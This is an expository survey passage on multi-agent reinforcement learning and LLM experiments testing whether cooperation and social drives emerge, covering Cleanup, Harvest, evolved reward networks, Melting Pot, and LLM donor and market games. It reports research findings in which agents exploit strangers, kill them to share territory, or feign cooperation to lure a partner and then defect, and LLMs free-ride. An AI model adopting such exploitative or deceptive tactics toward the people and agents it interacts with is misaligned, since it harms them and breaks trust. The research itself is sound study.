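Much of the research on this question uses two video games, Cleanup and Harvest. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes five-player versions that last 1,000 steps. An apple is worth one point in both games, and players see only the area around them.

Cleanup is the river-cleaning game that McKee and colleagues later used to compare agents with people. The river starts too dirty for any apples to grow, so nobody can score until someone cleans it, and more waste keeps appearing.

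Harvest requires restraint instead of work. An empty spot with at least three apples nearby has a 5 percent chance per step of growing a new one, so regrowth takes 20 steps on average. With one apple nearby, the average is 200 steps, and with none, the spot stays empty. A player who eats the last apple in a patch gets one point and destroys the patch for everyone.

In both games, a player can spend one point to fine another player 50. Some versions of Harvest instead have a beam that temporarily removes players. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents in such a version learned to remove their rivals, and the apples eventually lasted because fewer players were taking them. A lasting supply of apples is therefore not enough to show that agents have learned restraint.

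### Guilt and envy written by hand

Ordinary selfish learners do badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that economists use to explain why people share money with strangers. An agent's reward became

points − α × (how far others are ahead) − β × (how far the agent is ahead)

Both gaps are averages over the other players, based on each player's recent earnings. The researchers compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt, and tested the two separately.

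Guilt worked in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. But most of the group had to feel guilt, because selfish players took advantage of those who did. Envy did not help, probably because fining free-riders doesn't teach them to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining players who took too many, although the group lost many points to fines.

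These drives worked by giving agents immediate feedback about a delayed consequence. The damage from eating too many apples comes later, but the extra reward signal for guilt or envy changes as soon as the scores diverge. When the researchers delayed that signal, its benefit disappeared.

The agents also acted on their drives when doing so brought them no practical benefit. In one simple test, guilty agents gave away apples they could have eaten. In another, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained none themselves. One would expect agents with social drives to behave this way, spite included, but people had written the drives. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could produce them.

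### Evolving the reward function

A year later, Wang, Hughes and colleagues let selection shape the social part of the reward in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019). Their experiment combined the two nested processes described earlier, which makes it the closest yet to a direct test of whether multi-agent training can evolve social instincts.

The team trained a population of 50 agents and drew five for each game of Cleanup or Harvest. An agent's reward was its points plus the output of a small neural network called a reward network. The network's input was how much each of the five players had earned recently, with older points counting for less. An apple lost half its weight after about 27 steps. The output was

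v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f is the list of the five players' recent earnings. The network contains only 14 numbers, ten in w₁ and w₂ and four in the rest of the formula. Depending on these numbers, co-players' success could raise an agent's reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Reinforcement learning trained each policy to increase the total reward, including the reward network's contribution. Fitness included only points from the game, averaged over many games, so a network could not spread just by making its agent's reward larger. Copies of successful agents replaced weaker ones. Each copy kept the original's learned policy, and the numbers in its reward network occasionally changed by 0.1.

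Wang and colleagues compared several arrangements:

| Reward network | Partners | Fitness of the reward network | Cleanup score | Harvest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Cooperators together | – | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | Agent's own points | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Cooperators together | Agent's own points | Very high | Very high |
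| One shared by all five players | Random | Group's total points | Very high | Very high |

The scores are totals for the group. In Harvest, 400 is roughly what players collect if they all take apples as fast as they can. In Cleanup, a score of zero means the river stayed too dirty for apples to grow.

Individual reward networks helped little when partners were random, as expected from the example of the two groups. An agent that finds its co-players' success rewarding may clean the river, but its four co-players then eat the apples and score higher, so selection copies them instead.

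To put cooperators together, a program ranked the agents and grouped those with similar ranks. It ranked them in Cleanup by how much they had cleaned in the previous game, and in Harvest by how far their score had fallen below the group's average. Agents with individual reward networks then did very well, but agents without them did no better than before. The heritable drive achieved what learning alone did not, probably because cleaning brought better partners only in the next game, whereas agents learned only from the current one. Selection averaged scores over many games, so it could favour a drive whose benefits came later.

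In the last arrangement, reward networks formed a separate population. The program drew one for each game and gave it to all five players, whose policies still competed on their individual points. These groups did as well as both the matched cooperators and the agents with handwritten inequity aversion.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the reward network each player's prediction of its future rewards instead of its recent earnings. Agents with a shared reward network still outperformed agents without one, but training was less stable and scores were generally lower than with recent earnings. The predictions are poor early in training, so the network probably had little useful information when agents most needed it.

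### The drives that evolved

The best shared networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, v₁ and v₂, ended up near zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a simple drive to find other players' rewards rewarding. This drive resembles sympathy more than guilt, because the agent doesn't need to compare its own earnings with anyone else's.

In Harvest, both weights were large but had opposite signs. A network like that can reward an agent for others' success up to a point and penalize the agent beyond it. For example, if s is what the others have recently earned, then max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 3) rises until s reaches 3 and then falls. This would suit Harvest, where a player who is doing very well may be stripping the trees. The researchers suggest something similar, but they base it only on the weights and did not test how agents responded to particular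 co-players.

The weights on individual co-players were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Co-players changed at random from game to game, so there was little selection pressure to treat them differently. The evolved drives therefore contained nothing like friendship or loyalty. They also depended on the game, since drives that evolved in Cleanup would reward agents when others succeeded, while drives that evolved in Harvest might penalize them for it.

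### What the designers supplied

In both successful arrangements, the designers supplied the assortment. The matching program had an exact record of how much each agent had cleaned, and agents could not falsify it. Its measure for Harvest was cruder, since an agent can score below average either by holding back or by being bad at finding apples.

Sharing a reward network had a similar effect. All five players had the same drive, so with respect to that drive they were clones, with a relatedness of 1. The group's total score was the sum of what the network's five carriers earned. Hamilton's rule would therefore predict this result for clones, although Wang and colleagues describe it as group selection. Nothing in the agents' environment led them to share a network.

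The experiment is still strong evidence for part of the idea. Nobody programmed the reward networks to value other players' success, yet selection produced a drive that worked as well as one based on decades of research on human behaviour. Evolving a simple social drive may not be very hard once there is assortment.

The designers also let every agent see exactly how much the others had earned. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and propose replacing it with a signal like a smile or a frown, which could be unreliable or deceptive. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) does without this information. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then applied the same predictions to other agents' situations to estimate the reward it would get in their place. Byrnes proposes a similar mechanism for human empathy.

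Estimating others' rewards worked well in Clean Up. Agents that did this and disliked inequality shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, though they collected about 12 percent fewer apples than the most productive agents, which saw others' true rewards and valued their success. The most productive agents collected 1,530 apples per game, but two of the five did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The estimates were less useful in Harvest, where agents that saw the true rewards collected the most.

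The method is a limited substitute for an evolved detector. During training, each agent received a full record of what the others saw and did. When the researchers restricted each agent's view to its surroundings, cooperation based on dislike of inequality collapsed, but cooperation based on valuing others' success survived. The method also assumes that all agents enjoy the same things. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the other three did, the others had no way of knowing. Because the researchers wrote the social preferences themselves, the experiment doesn't explain why an agent would come to care about another's welfare, only how it could detect it.

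### Letting agents choose their partners

Assortment doesn't require a matching program if agents can choose their partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), selfish agents each picked a partner every round after seeing what all the others had done in their last game. The chosen agent could not refuse. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector played a cooperator, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator earned 0.

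Agents with random partners quickly learned to defect. Those that could choose went through a longer development:

1. They all learned to defect, because they had not yet learned to choose well.
2. After about 2,500 rounds of training, they had learned to pick cooperators and exploit them.
3. From about 5,000 rounds, cooperators that other agents often chose began to earn more, and many agents learned to retaliate against defectors.
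4. After about 15,000 rounds, most agents played tit-for-tat and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

Agents that retaliated were chosen as partners less often. Others saw only an agent's last move, so one that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and for a time earned the most, but they relied on the retaliators to limit defection.

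The agents produced this assortment themselves, although the designers made everyone's last move visible. Their rewards were purely selfish throughout, and cooperating was a way to attract partners, so the assortment did not give them a social drive.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out when choosing partners helps selfish learners. In their model, two agents stay together if both cooperate, and otherwise the agent gets a new partner at random. Over two rounds, the advantage of being more cooperative is

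b × (variance in how often agents cooperate) − 2c

An agent loses c each time it cooperates but improves its chance of keeping a good partner. That chance is worth nothing if all agents cooperate equally often, because a new partner is then as good as the old one. The variance in how often agents cooperate is greatest, at 0.25, when half always cooperate and half never do. If relationships last two rounds, the variance must exceed about 0.07 for cooperation to be worthwhile when b = 3 and c = 0.1, as in the researchers' simulations. When b = 3 and c = 1, as in the helping game, no variance is high enough, and relationships must last longer.

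A rule that keeps only pairs of defectors together works equally well over two rounds, because it leaves defectors stuck with each other. In simulations of 1,000 agents, both rules split the population into a cooperative cluster and a selfish one. Population-based training could work against this split by making the population more uniform.

Russell and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which agents learned when to leave a partner. The agents came to stay with cooperators and leave defectors because this protected them from exploitation. Assortment can therefore arise from self-interest, without a rule set by the designer, if agents are free to leave.

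Giving agents more information about their partners can reduce cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) let 32 agents choose partners and, in some populations, showed them each opponent's identity. When agents could see only an opponent's last move, also knowing its identity reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30 percent of games. Selfish agents had learned to recognise and exploit those that always cooperated, and to avoid those that retaliated. The effect was no longer significant when agents could see an opponent's last five or ten moves. In McKee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, players cleaned more when others could identify them.

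Assortment can also undermine itself. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* simulates a population in which individuals inherit both their willingness to cooperate and their tendency to form ties at random. Cooperation spread while random ties were rare. But once nearly everyone cooperated, individuals benefited from forming ties with anyone, so selection favoured those who were less choosy. Defectors could then easily find cooperators to exploit, and cooperation collapsed. An evolved wariness of strangers might disappear in the same way if strangers were kind for a long time.

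### Groups that form by themselves

Group selection can also arise without a designer dividing the population into groups. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, Hermsen (2022) simulated organisms that move, reproduce and die on a flat surface. Each inherits a level of altruism, which reduces its own reproduction and increases that of its neighbours. The organisms also compete for resources, and in the main simulations competition reached four times as far as help.

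All the organisms began as non-altruists. As altruism evolved, they gathered into separate colonies, which grew and split in two. Selfish mutants eventually took over and destroyed each colony, but more altruistic colonies lasted longer and split more often, so altruism persisted in the population as a whole. No program scored the colonies or decided which would reproduce. Altruism evolved only when colonies could form, which required organisms to move slowly and to compete over clearly longer distances than they helped. If altruists compete mainly with the neighbours they help, much of the benefit cancels out.

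These organisms had a fixed level of altruism and did not learn, so the model provides no evidence about reward functions. In *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026) used more complex agents controlled by neural networks. Their agents gained energy by grazing or by touching richer neighbours, reproduced if they kept enough of it, and died if they ran out. The group kept using both sources of energy, which helped it avoid exhausting a single one. But the researchers designed the members of a group to share much of their neural network, and they decided what made a group successful.

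Competition between groups may also promote cooperation more effectively when individuals meet repeatedly. In the simulations in *Super-additive cooperation*, the two together often allowed cooperation to spread within groups when neither was enough alone. Experiments that test one pressure at a time could therefore underestimate what an environment combining several would produce, including hostility towards other groups.

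A more demanding version of Wang and colleagues' experiment would put heritable reward networks into a world like Hermsen's. Agents would reproduce after eating enough, and their offspring would start nearby with slightly altered reward networks. No program would match cooperators or add up a group's score. If Hermsen's results carried over, concern for others would evolve only when agents moved slowly and competed over longer distances than they helped. Colonies would also have to last long enough for agents to learn from their drives, because selection can't favour a drive until it changes an agent's behaviour.

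## Melting Pot: whether cooperation survives meeting strangers

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may have learned only how to deal with those partners. Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up, and two learn to clean the river while the other five learn to eat apples. The group does well, but the five can't clean, and the two cleaners may never have met anyone who ignores their signals or shoots at them. The arrangement could collapse if strangers replaced a few members.

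Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, found an extreme case in a game about keeping chemical reactions going. One group of agents averaged 238 points each when playing together, as in training. When copies of a single member filled every place, the average fell to 1.5. Some agents had specialised and depended on others to do the rest of the work.

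Strangers are also difficult because an agent doesn't know what they will do. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent has to cooperate with like-minded strangers, resist those who try to exploit it, and adapt to unfamiliar customs. They say a core difficulty is exposing agents to enough kinds of behaviour during training.

Melting Pot is a set of tests DeepMind built to measure whether cooperation survives meeting strangers. The name refers to people from different cultures mixing when they move to the same place.

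### How a test works

1. Researchers choose an environment, such as Clean Up, and train a group of agents in it by any method they like.
2. The benchmark's designers separately train other agents, called the background population, in the same environment. The researchers' agents never meet them during training.
3. A test scenario gives some places in the game to the researchers' agents and the rest to background agents.
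4. The tested agents play without any further learning.
5. Their score is the average number of points they collect. The strangers' points don't count.

The tested agents already know the map and the rules, so if they do worse than in training, the likely cause is the company.

In "resident" scenarios, the tested agents are the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers arrive. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and may have to notice and follow the strangers' customs. The 2021 version also had scenarios with no strangers, in which every player was a copy of the same agent, as in the chemistry example. These test what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

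The designers produce different kinds of stranger by giving background agents special rewards, such as a reward for cleaning. They can also combine several trained behaviours with a short script, such as one that makes an agent clean only when others are cleaning.

A stranger can act like a trustworthy partner without having learned to trust. In a version of Harvest, two players must guard the two entrances to a room of apples, and each has to trust the other not to strip the trees. The designers did not know how to train trust, so during training they penalised background agents for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each agent learned only to avoid the line, but as a result it guarded one entrance and ate only from its own half, as a good partner would.

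The first version of Melting Pot had 21 environments and, by Google DeepMind's (2021) count, more than 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. The second version, described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022), has more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios.

### Three free-riders at the river

In one Clean Up scenario, four tested agents play with three strangers who never clean. Cleaning works only at close range, so a player has to leave the orchard to do it.

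The four agents have to do all the cleaning, while the three free-riders wait in the orchard and eat whatever grows. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four should clean at the same time. Apples then grow so fast that the free-riders can't finish them before the cleaners get back.

The scenario is also hard for agents that have divided up the work, because the program draws the four agents at random from the seven that trained together. If only two of the seven had learned to clean, and each draw is independent, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26 percent.

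Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, for a billion steps each. Selfish agents, rewarded only for their own apples, earned nothing even in training, because nobody cleaned. Agents rewarded for the group's average did much better, and the best of them averaged 189 apples each in training. With three free-riders, they averaged 28. Much of that drop was unavoidable, since the free-riders took a share and did no work. But when every player was a copy of one of these agents, with no free-riders, the average was only 13.5. The agents had apparently relied on a division of labour as well as on one another's cooperation.

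### Selfish, group-minded and exploitative agents

Leibo and colleagues compared selfish and group-minded agents with "exploiters", which trained selfishly in the test scenario itself, against the same strangers they would meet in the test. The table gives average points per tested agent. The selfish and group-minded agents used the algorithm that did best overall.

| Situation | Selfish | Group-minded | Exploiter |
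|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean Up**, in training | 0 | 188.6 | – |
| with three free-riders | 0 | 28.4 | 0 |
| with two strangers who clean if others do | 81.8 | 271.7 | 256.1 |
| **Harvest**, in training | 16.3 | 65.7 | – |
| with two greedy strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
| with six greedy strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma**, in training | 7.3 | 18.6 | – |
| with seven strangers who cooperate | 21.3 | 6.0 | 55.7 |
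| **Stag hunt**, in training | 26.8 | 25.4 | – |
| with seven strangers who hunt hare | 20.8 | 3.7 | 54.4 |

Group-minded agents did best in games where a group gets nothing unless someone works for it. In Clean Up, only they learned to do much better than acting at random. Even the exploiters earned nothing among the free-riders, because each of the four left the cleaning to the others.

In Harvest, which has sixteen players, group-minded agents did better than selfish ones with two greedy strangers in the game but worse with six. In training, selfish agents collected about half as many apples as agents that moved at random, which averaged 30. The random agents did better because they didn't strip the trees.

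The stag hunt shows how agents trained with cooperators can do badly among players who don't cooperate. Two players who hunt stag together get 4 points each, a player who hunts hare always gets 2, and a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Among seven hare hunters, an agent does best to hunt hare. The group-minded agents did little better than random agents, which scored 1.3. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents learned only to cooperate during training, so defectors could exploit them.

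Exploitation can't be the whole explanation, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, group-minded agents earned 18.6 points among themselves but only 6 among strangers who nearly always cooperated. The rule for ties may be one reason. When two players meet and earn the same amount, the one that started the encounter stays in the game and the other drops out for 200 steps. Agents rewarded for the group's average earned the same reward whichever of them stayed, so they may never have learned to start encounters first.

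To compare scenarios, Leibo and colleagues convert points to a scale:

score = (points − worst agent's points) / (best agent's points − worst agent's points)

The worst agent is usually one that acts at random, and the best is usually the exploiter. In the scenario with two strangers who clean if others do, random agents averaged 42 points and the group-minded agents did best with 271.7, a gap of 229.7. The selfish agents got 81.8 points, which is 39.8 more than the random agents, so their score is 39.8/229.7, or 0.17.

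The scale can mislead when random agents score very badly, as they do in the game Coins. A player gets one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses two. Every trained agent appears to do well compared with the random ones, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

Averaged over all the environments, group-minded agents scored lower than selfish ones in both versions of the benchmark, but other results changed between versions. In the second version, group-minded agents were among the best in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where they had done badly a year earlier. Both the scenarios and the algorithms had changed by then. The weakest of the three algorithms in 2021 came first in 2022, probably because the team had added a component that rescales rewards.

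However, strangers earned more on average alongside group-minded agents than alongside selfish ones, except in games about chemistry and cooking, where the group-minded agents had not learned the task. This is the most interesting result for the question of social drives, because a disposition formed among familiar partners benefited unfamiliar ones. But the designers had written the group's welfare into the reward, so the disposition did not evolve. It also didn't improve the agents' scores, which exclude the strangers' points.

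### The 2023 contest

In 2023, DeepMind and academic researchers ran a public contest on the problem. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that it drew more than 600 participants. Teams submitted agents for four games: Clean Up, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a game about planting berries, and a game about claiming territory. They could practise on 22 public scenarios, and some later received scores on 12 hidden ones. The final ranking used 51 hidden scenarios, with 80 games in each. Of the 23 teams that reached this stage, eight beat the best of DeepMind's earlier agents.

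The winning entry was a set of rules that people had written for each game, with no learning. In Clean Up, its agents walked to the west wall and lined up. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners, and the others at the wall went to eat for the rest of the game. The cleaners went to eat if they saw enough other players in the water.

In the territory game, each player starts in its own room and earns points from the walls it has claimed. The winning team's agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls, and each agent treated a neighbour that did not perform the routine as a stranger. Agents that met later greeted each other by firing the same beam. The agents attacked strangers they could reach, and from step 70 they broke through walls to find more territory.

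A signal like this could let copies of a network recognise and help one another while excluding everyone else. People invented this one, but the contest gave them a strong reason to, since it scored each team only on its own agents' points. Other teams had similar ideas. One had its agents line up in Clean Up to identify one another. Another planned to use an unpopular berry colour as a badge but discovered on the last day that it had confused red with blue.

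Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the strangers badly off. In one video, two teammates kill the only stranger in view and then share its territory. In another, an agent starts cleaning the river so that a reciprocating stranger will join in, then leaves to eat apples. Such behaviour was worst in agents with handwritten rules and milder in trained agents.

The learned entries suggest that training with varied partners is useful, but the teams did not compare methods carefully enough to show how much. When one team's agents trained only with each other in the berry game, they all soon planted the right colour, and then forgot how to punish anyone who didn't. The team switched to training four of its agents alongside twelve that acted at random. Another team added a selfish player to its training in Clean Up. A third tried training against the designers' background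 agents but gave up because this helped little and slowed training.

Even the successful entries adapted to strangers less well than their scores suggest. The top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others, and the winner was among the worst at the prisoner's dilemma. The hidden scenarios were also variations on the public ones, so teams knew roughly what kinds of strangers to expect. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have made the scenarios more varied, ranked teams game by game, and counted the strangers' welfare.

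### Language models among strangers

The next contest, in 2024, replaced video games with conversation. It ran in Concordia, a simulation where agents describe in words what they try to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for the 25 teams that submitted agents.

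In the five kinds of situation, friends had to agree on a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority. The final scenarios changed the time, the place and the strangers. Some strangers were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did.

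Every agent used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the code around it, which could give the agent a memory, do calculations or organise its instructions.

The average score was 0.43, where 0 was the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Agents' expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as needing persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the rational one in their skill at persuasion, while the lowest scorers were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

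Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have fitted their code too closely to those scenarios. The model also sometimes strayed from its goal or produced irrelevant text. The scores are weak evidence of how the far more capable models released since then would perform.

The contest is even weaker evidence about whether training agents together produces social drives, because nobody trained the model for the contest. Any consideration the agents showed came from the model's original training and the teams' instructions. Smith and colleagues did find that agents rated higher on traits such as fairness and empathy tended to score better. But another language model rated the agents by reading their conversations, and an agent could sound fair because fairness was a good tactic.

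### Where the benchmark stands

As of 2026, it is hard to say how much agents have improved at dealing with strangers. Trivedi and colleagues called Melting Pot an unsolved problem, with plenty of room for improvement in most scenarios. The tests are still available, and the PyPI page for the official package, *dm-meltingpot*, now lists more than 256 scenarios. But a paper can report results on Melting Pot without testing agents on strangers.

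*CoDreamer* (2024), for example, uses four of the games to study communication between agents and leaves out the test scenarios. It also gives all the agents a shared reward, which removes any conflict of interest. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five games and tests them on a sixth. This test is demanding, but it changes the rules as well as the other agents, so the results aren't comparable with the original scores.

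Other researchers have reanalyzed the 2023 entries. *Beyond the high score* (2025) replaces the single ranking with a profile of each entry's cooperative abilities. The profile is more informative because an agent can be good at defending itself and poor at cooperating, and an average hides the difference.

### Telling a drive from a skill

A high score in Melting Pot shows that agents can do well for themselves among strangers, which often requires cooperation. Agents can do this without caring about the strangers, and in some scenarios caring would lower the score.

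This is easy to calculate in Coins. Taking a coin of the partner's colour gives the agent 1 point and takes 2 from the partner. If the agent's reward is its own points plus w times its partner's, taking the coin is worth 1 − 2w, so an agent with w above 1/2 will leave it. In one scenario, the partner always leaves the agent's coins alone, whatever the agent does. An agent scores highest there by taking every coin it can reach, so one with a strong concern for others would score lower. In other Coins scenarios the partner retaliates, and a purely selfish agent does best by cooperating. A selfish agent that could tell the two kinds of partner apart would do very well in all of these scenarios.

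The same is true of a prisoner's dilemma scenario in which seven strangers cooperate until other players have defected on them twice, and then defect for the rest of the game. Leibo and colleagues note that the best strategy is probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect, when the strangers have no time left to retaliate.

A more basic limitation is that Melting Pot tests only the agents' policies, because the agents don't learn during the test. The reward networks that Wang and colleagues evolved, for example, could be removed before the test without changing the result. To find out whether a drive in the reward function lasts, researchers would have to let the agents keep learning among the strangers.

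Coins could test whether an agent has such a drive and measure how strong it is. Experimenters would pair each agent with a stranger that always cooperates, never retaliates and can't tell anyone else what happened. They would vary how many points the agent gets for taking one of its partner's coins, while the partner would still lose 2 points each time. An agent should take a coin worth x points only if x is greater than 2w, where w is the weight it gives its partner's points. A selfish agent would eventually take them all. If an agent went on leaving coins worth 0.8 points but learned to take coins worth 1.2, its w would be between 0.4 and 0.6.

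An agent could pass this test out of habit, because if it never tries taking its partner's coins, it will not discover that it can do so safely. The experimenters would need to make agents try it occasionally, and keep the test running until selfish agents trained to cooperate had stopped cooperating. They could also add coins that belong to nobody and swap the two players' colours halfway through. An agent that took the unowned coins and, after the swap, left coins of its partner's new colour alone would be responding to the harm and not just to a colour it had learned to avoid.

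Announcing the last round would test the same thing in another way, provided that the agent understands the announcement. Experimenters could check this in Harvest, where an agent alone in an orchard has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the game is nearly over, because sparing it allows more to grow. They could show lone agents a countdown and see whether the agents strip the trees at the end. Agents that do so understand that the future no longer matters. The experimenters would then put these agents in a prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative stranger and the same countdown. If the agents still cooperated in the last round, after enough practice to learn that defecting would go unpunished, they could not be doing so in the hope of future help.

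The winning entry of 2023 suggests another test, in which agents that have learned to recognise their own group meet strangers that copy its signals and group members that don't give them. If the agents helped the strangers and attacked the group members, their concern would be for whoever gave the signal, not for the group.

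## Populations of language models under competition and selection

Unlike the agents in Gathering and Cleanup, language models have social habits before anyone trains them together, because they have learned from human writing. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was charitable when it had more than other players and envious when it had less. Hughes and colleagues had to write guilt and envy into their agents' rewards to produce this behavior, but GPT-4 seems to have picked up something similar from its training.

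Language models have already learned social behaviour from the text they were trained on, so the question is whether further training strengthens, redirects or erodes it. Experiments are also harder to interpret, since a group of models may cooperate only because people do so in that text.

### Passing strategies between generations

Selection can act on language models without changing their weights. Vallinder and Hughes applied it to strategies that the models wrote in plain English, using a donor game that tests indirect reciprocity. Twelve agents running the same model start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round, a donor chooses how much to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, but the donor can see what share the recipient gave away last time, and what the recipient's partner gave before that, up to three steps back.

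After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, and ran the whole experiment five times with each of three models from 2024.

If every donor gave away everything, agents would finish with 30,720 units on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet evolved cooperation in three of its five runs. GPT-4o's societies became slightly poorer over the generations in all five runs, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash societies improved for a while and then crashed. One first-generation Claude strategy began by giving 40 percent, while one from the tenth generation began by giving 62 percent and used a formula to weigh the last three donations. For GPT-4o, a first-generation strategy began by giving 20 percent and a tenth-generation strategy began by giving 6 percent.

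Claude's success may have depended on how much the first generation donated. That generation's average donations were 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three runs that succeeded, and 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

In another version of the experiment, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's societies became richer, although their agents punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

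It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. Agents survived by being richer than others in their own society, so a society's overall wealth gave its members no advantage. Generosity could spread by selection only if generous agents received more in return. In Claude's best run, selection favoured generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so each model may have been drifting towards its own usual level of generosity.

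Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, measured this kind of drift by including a population without selection. Their 20 agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. The agents answered arithmetic problems for pay. When one went bankrupt, the program replaced it with an agent whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a successful agent's. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they wrote. In the population without selection, the program instead chose at random which agents to remove and copy.

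| | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for each token | 37% | 10% |
| No selection | 38% | 67% |

Accuracy rose about half as much without selection as it did in the market that fined mistakes. With only ten runs, the rise without selection could be chance, but researchers without this comparison would have credited selection with the whole improvement.

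Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though no rule opposed it, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. The agents never learned how they were paid, so they could not have planned the collapse. Consideration for others might disappear in the same way if it takes extra words or time and nothing in the market rewards it.

A strategy that evolves in a prompt is very different from a drive, because the agent goes back to behaving like the original model when the prompt is removed.

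### Newer models and larger populations

The models that Vallinder and Hughes tested are now obsolete, and the later studies most like theirs use other games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (2026) found that every modern model it tested always defected in ordinary social dilemmas.

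The models in *CoopEval* were told to pursue selfish goals, so they may have defected partly because they were following instructions. They cooperated more when the researchers added mechanisms that made cooperation worthwhile, and selection under those mechanisms increased cooperation further. The models explained most of their decisions at least partly in terms of self-interest. They were therefore cooperating as a strategy, and the result provides little evidence about whether they would help someone who could not benefit them.

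Whether selection favours cooperation also depends on who competes with whom. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a game in which a group may lose out if its members don't contribute enough to reach a shared target. When agents competed only with others in their own group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. Groups then reached the target less often than if the models had been picked at random. With only seven or eight agents in the population, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead when the risk of loss was moderate or high.

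In a larger population, free-riders also compete with agents from tables that reached their target, as in the earlier example of two groups. The result was less stable when selection was weak or the researchers removed one of the candidate models.

Users' choices of AI assistants could also create selection pressure. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who differed in their preferred model and the general direction they gave it, and let less successful users imitate more successful ones. If selfish assistants did better for their users, they could spread this way even if no one intended to make assistants more selfish.

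An agent's results also depend heavily on its partner. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) paired 15 models with one another and found that Claude 4.5 Opus was the best partner for 12 of them, while Grok 4.1 Fast was the worst for 14. A model that looks cooperative when it plays against itself may do much less good when paired with other models, mostly because a cooperator and a defector can't reach mutual cooperation.

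### Whether reasoning makes models more selfish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often became free-riders, even though reasoning might be expected to help them see the benefits of cooperation more clearly.

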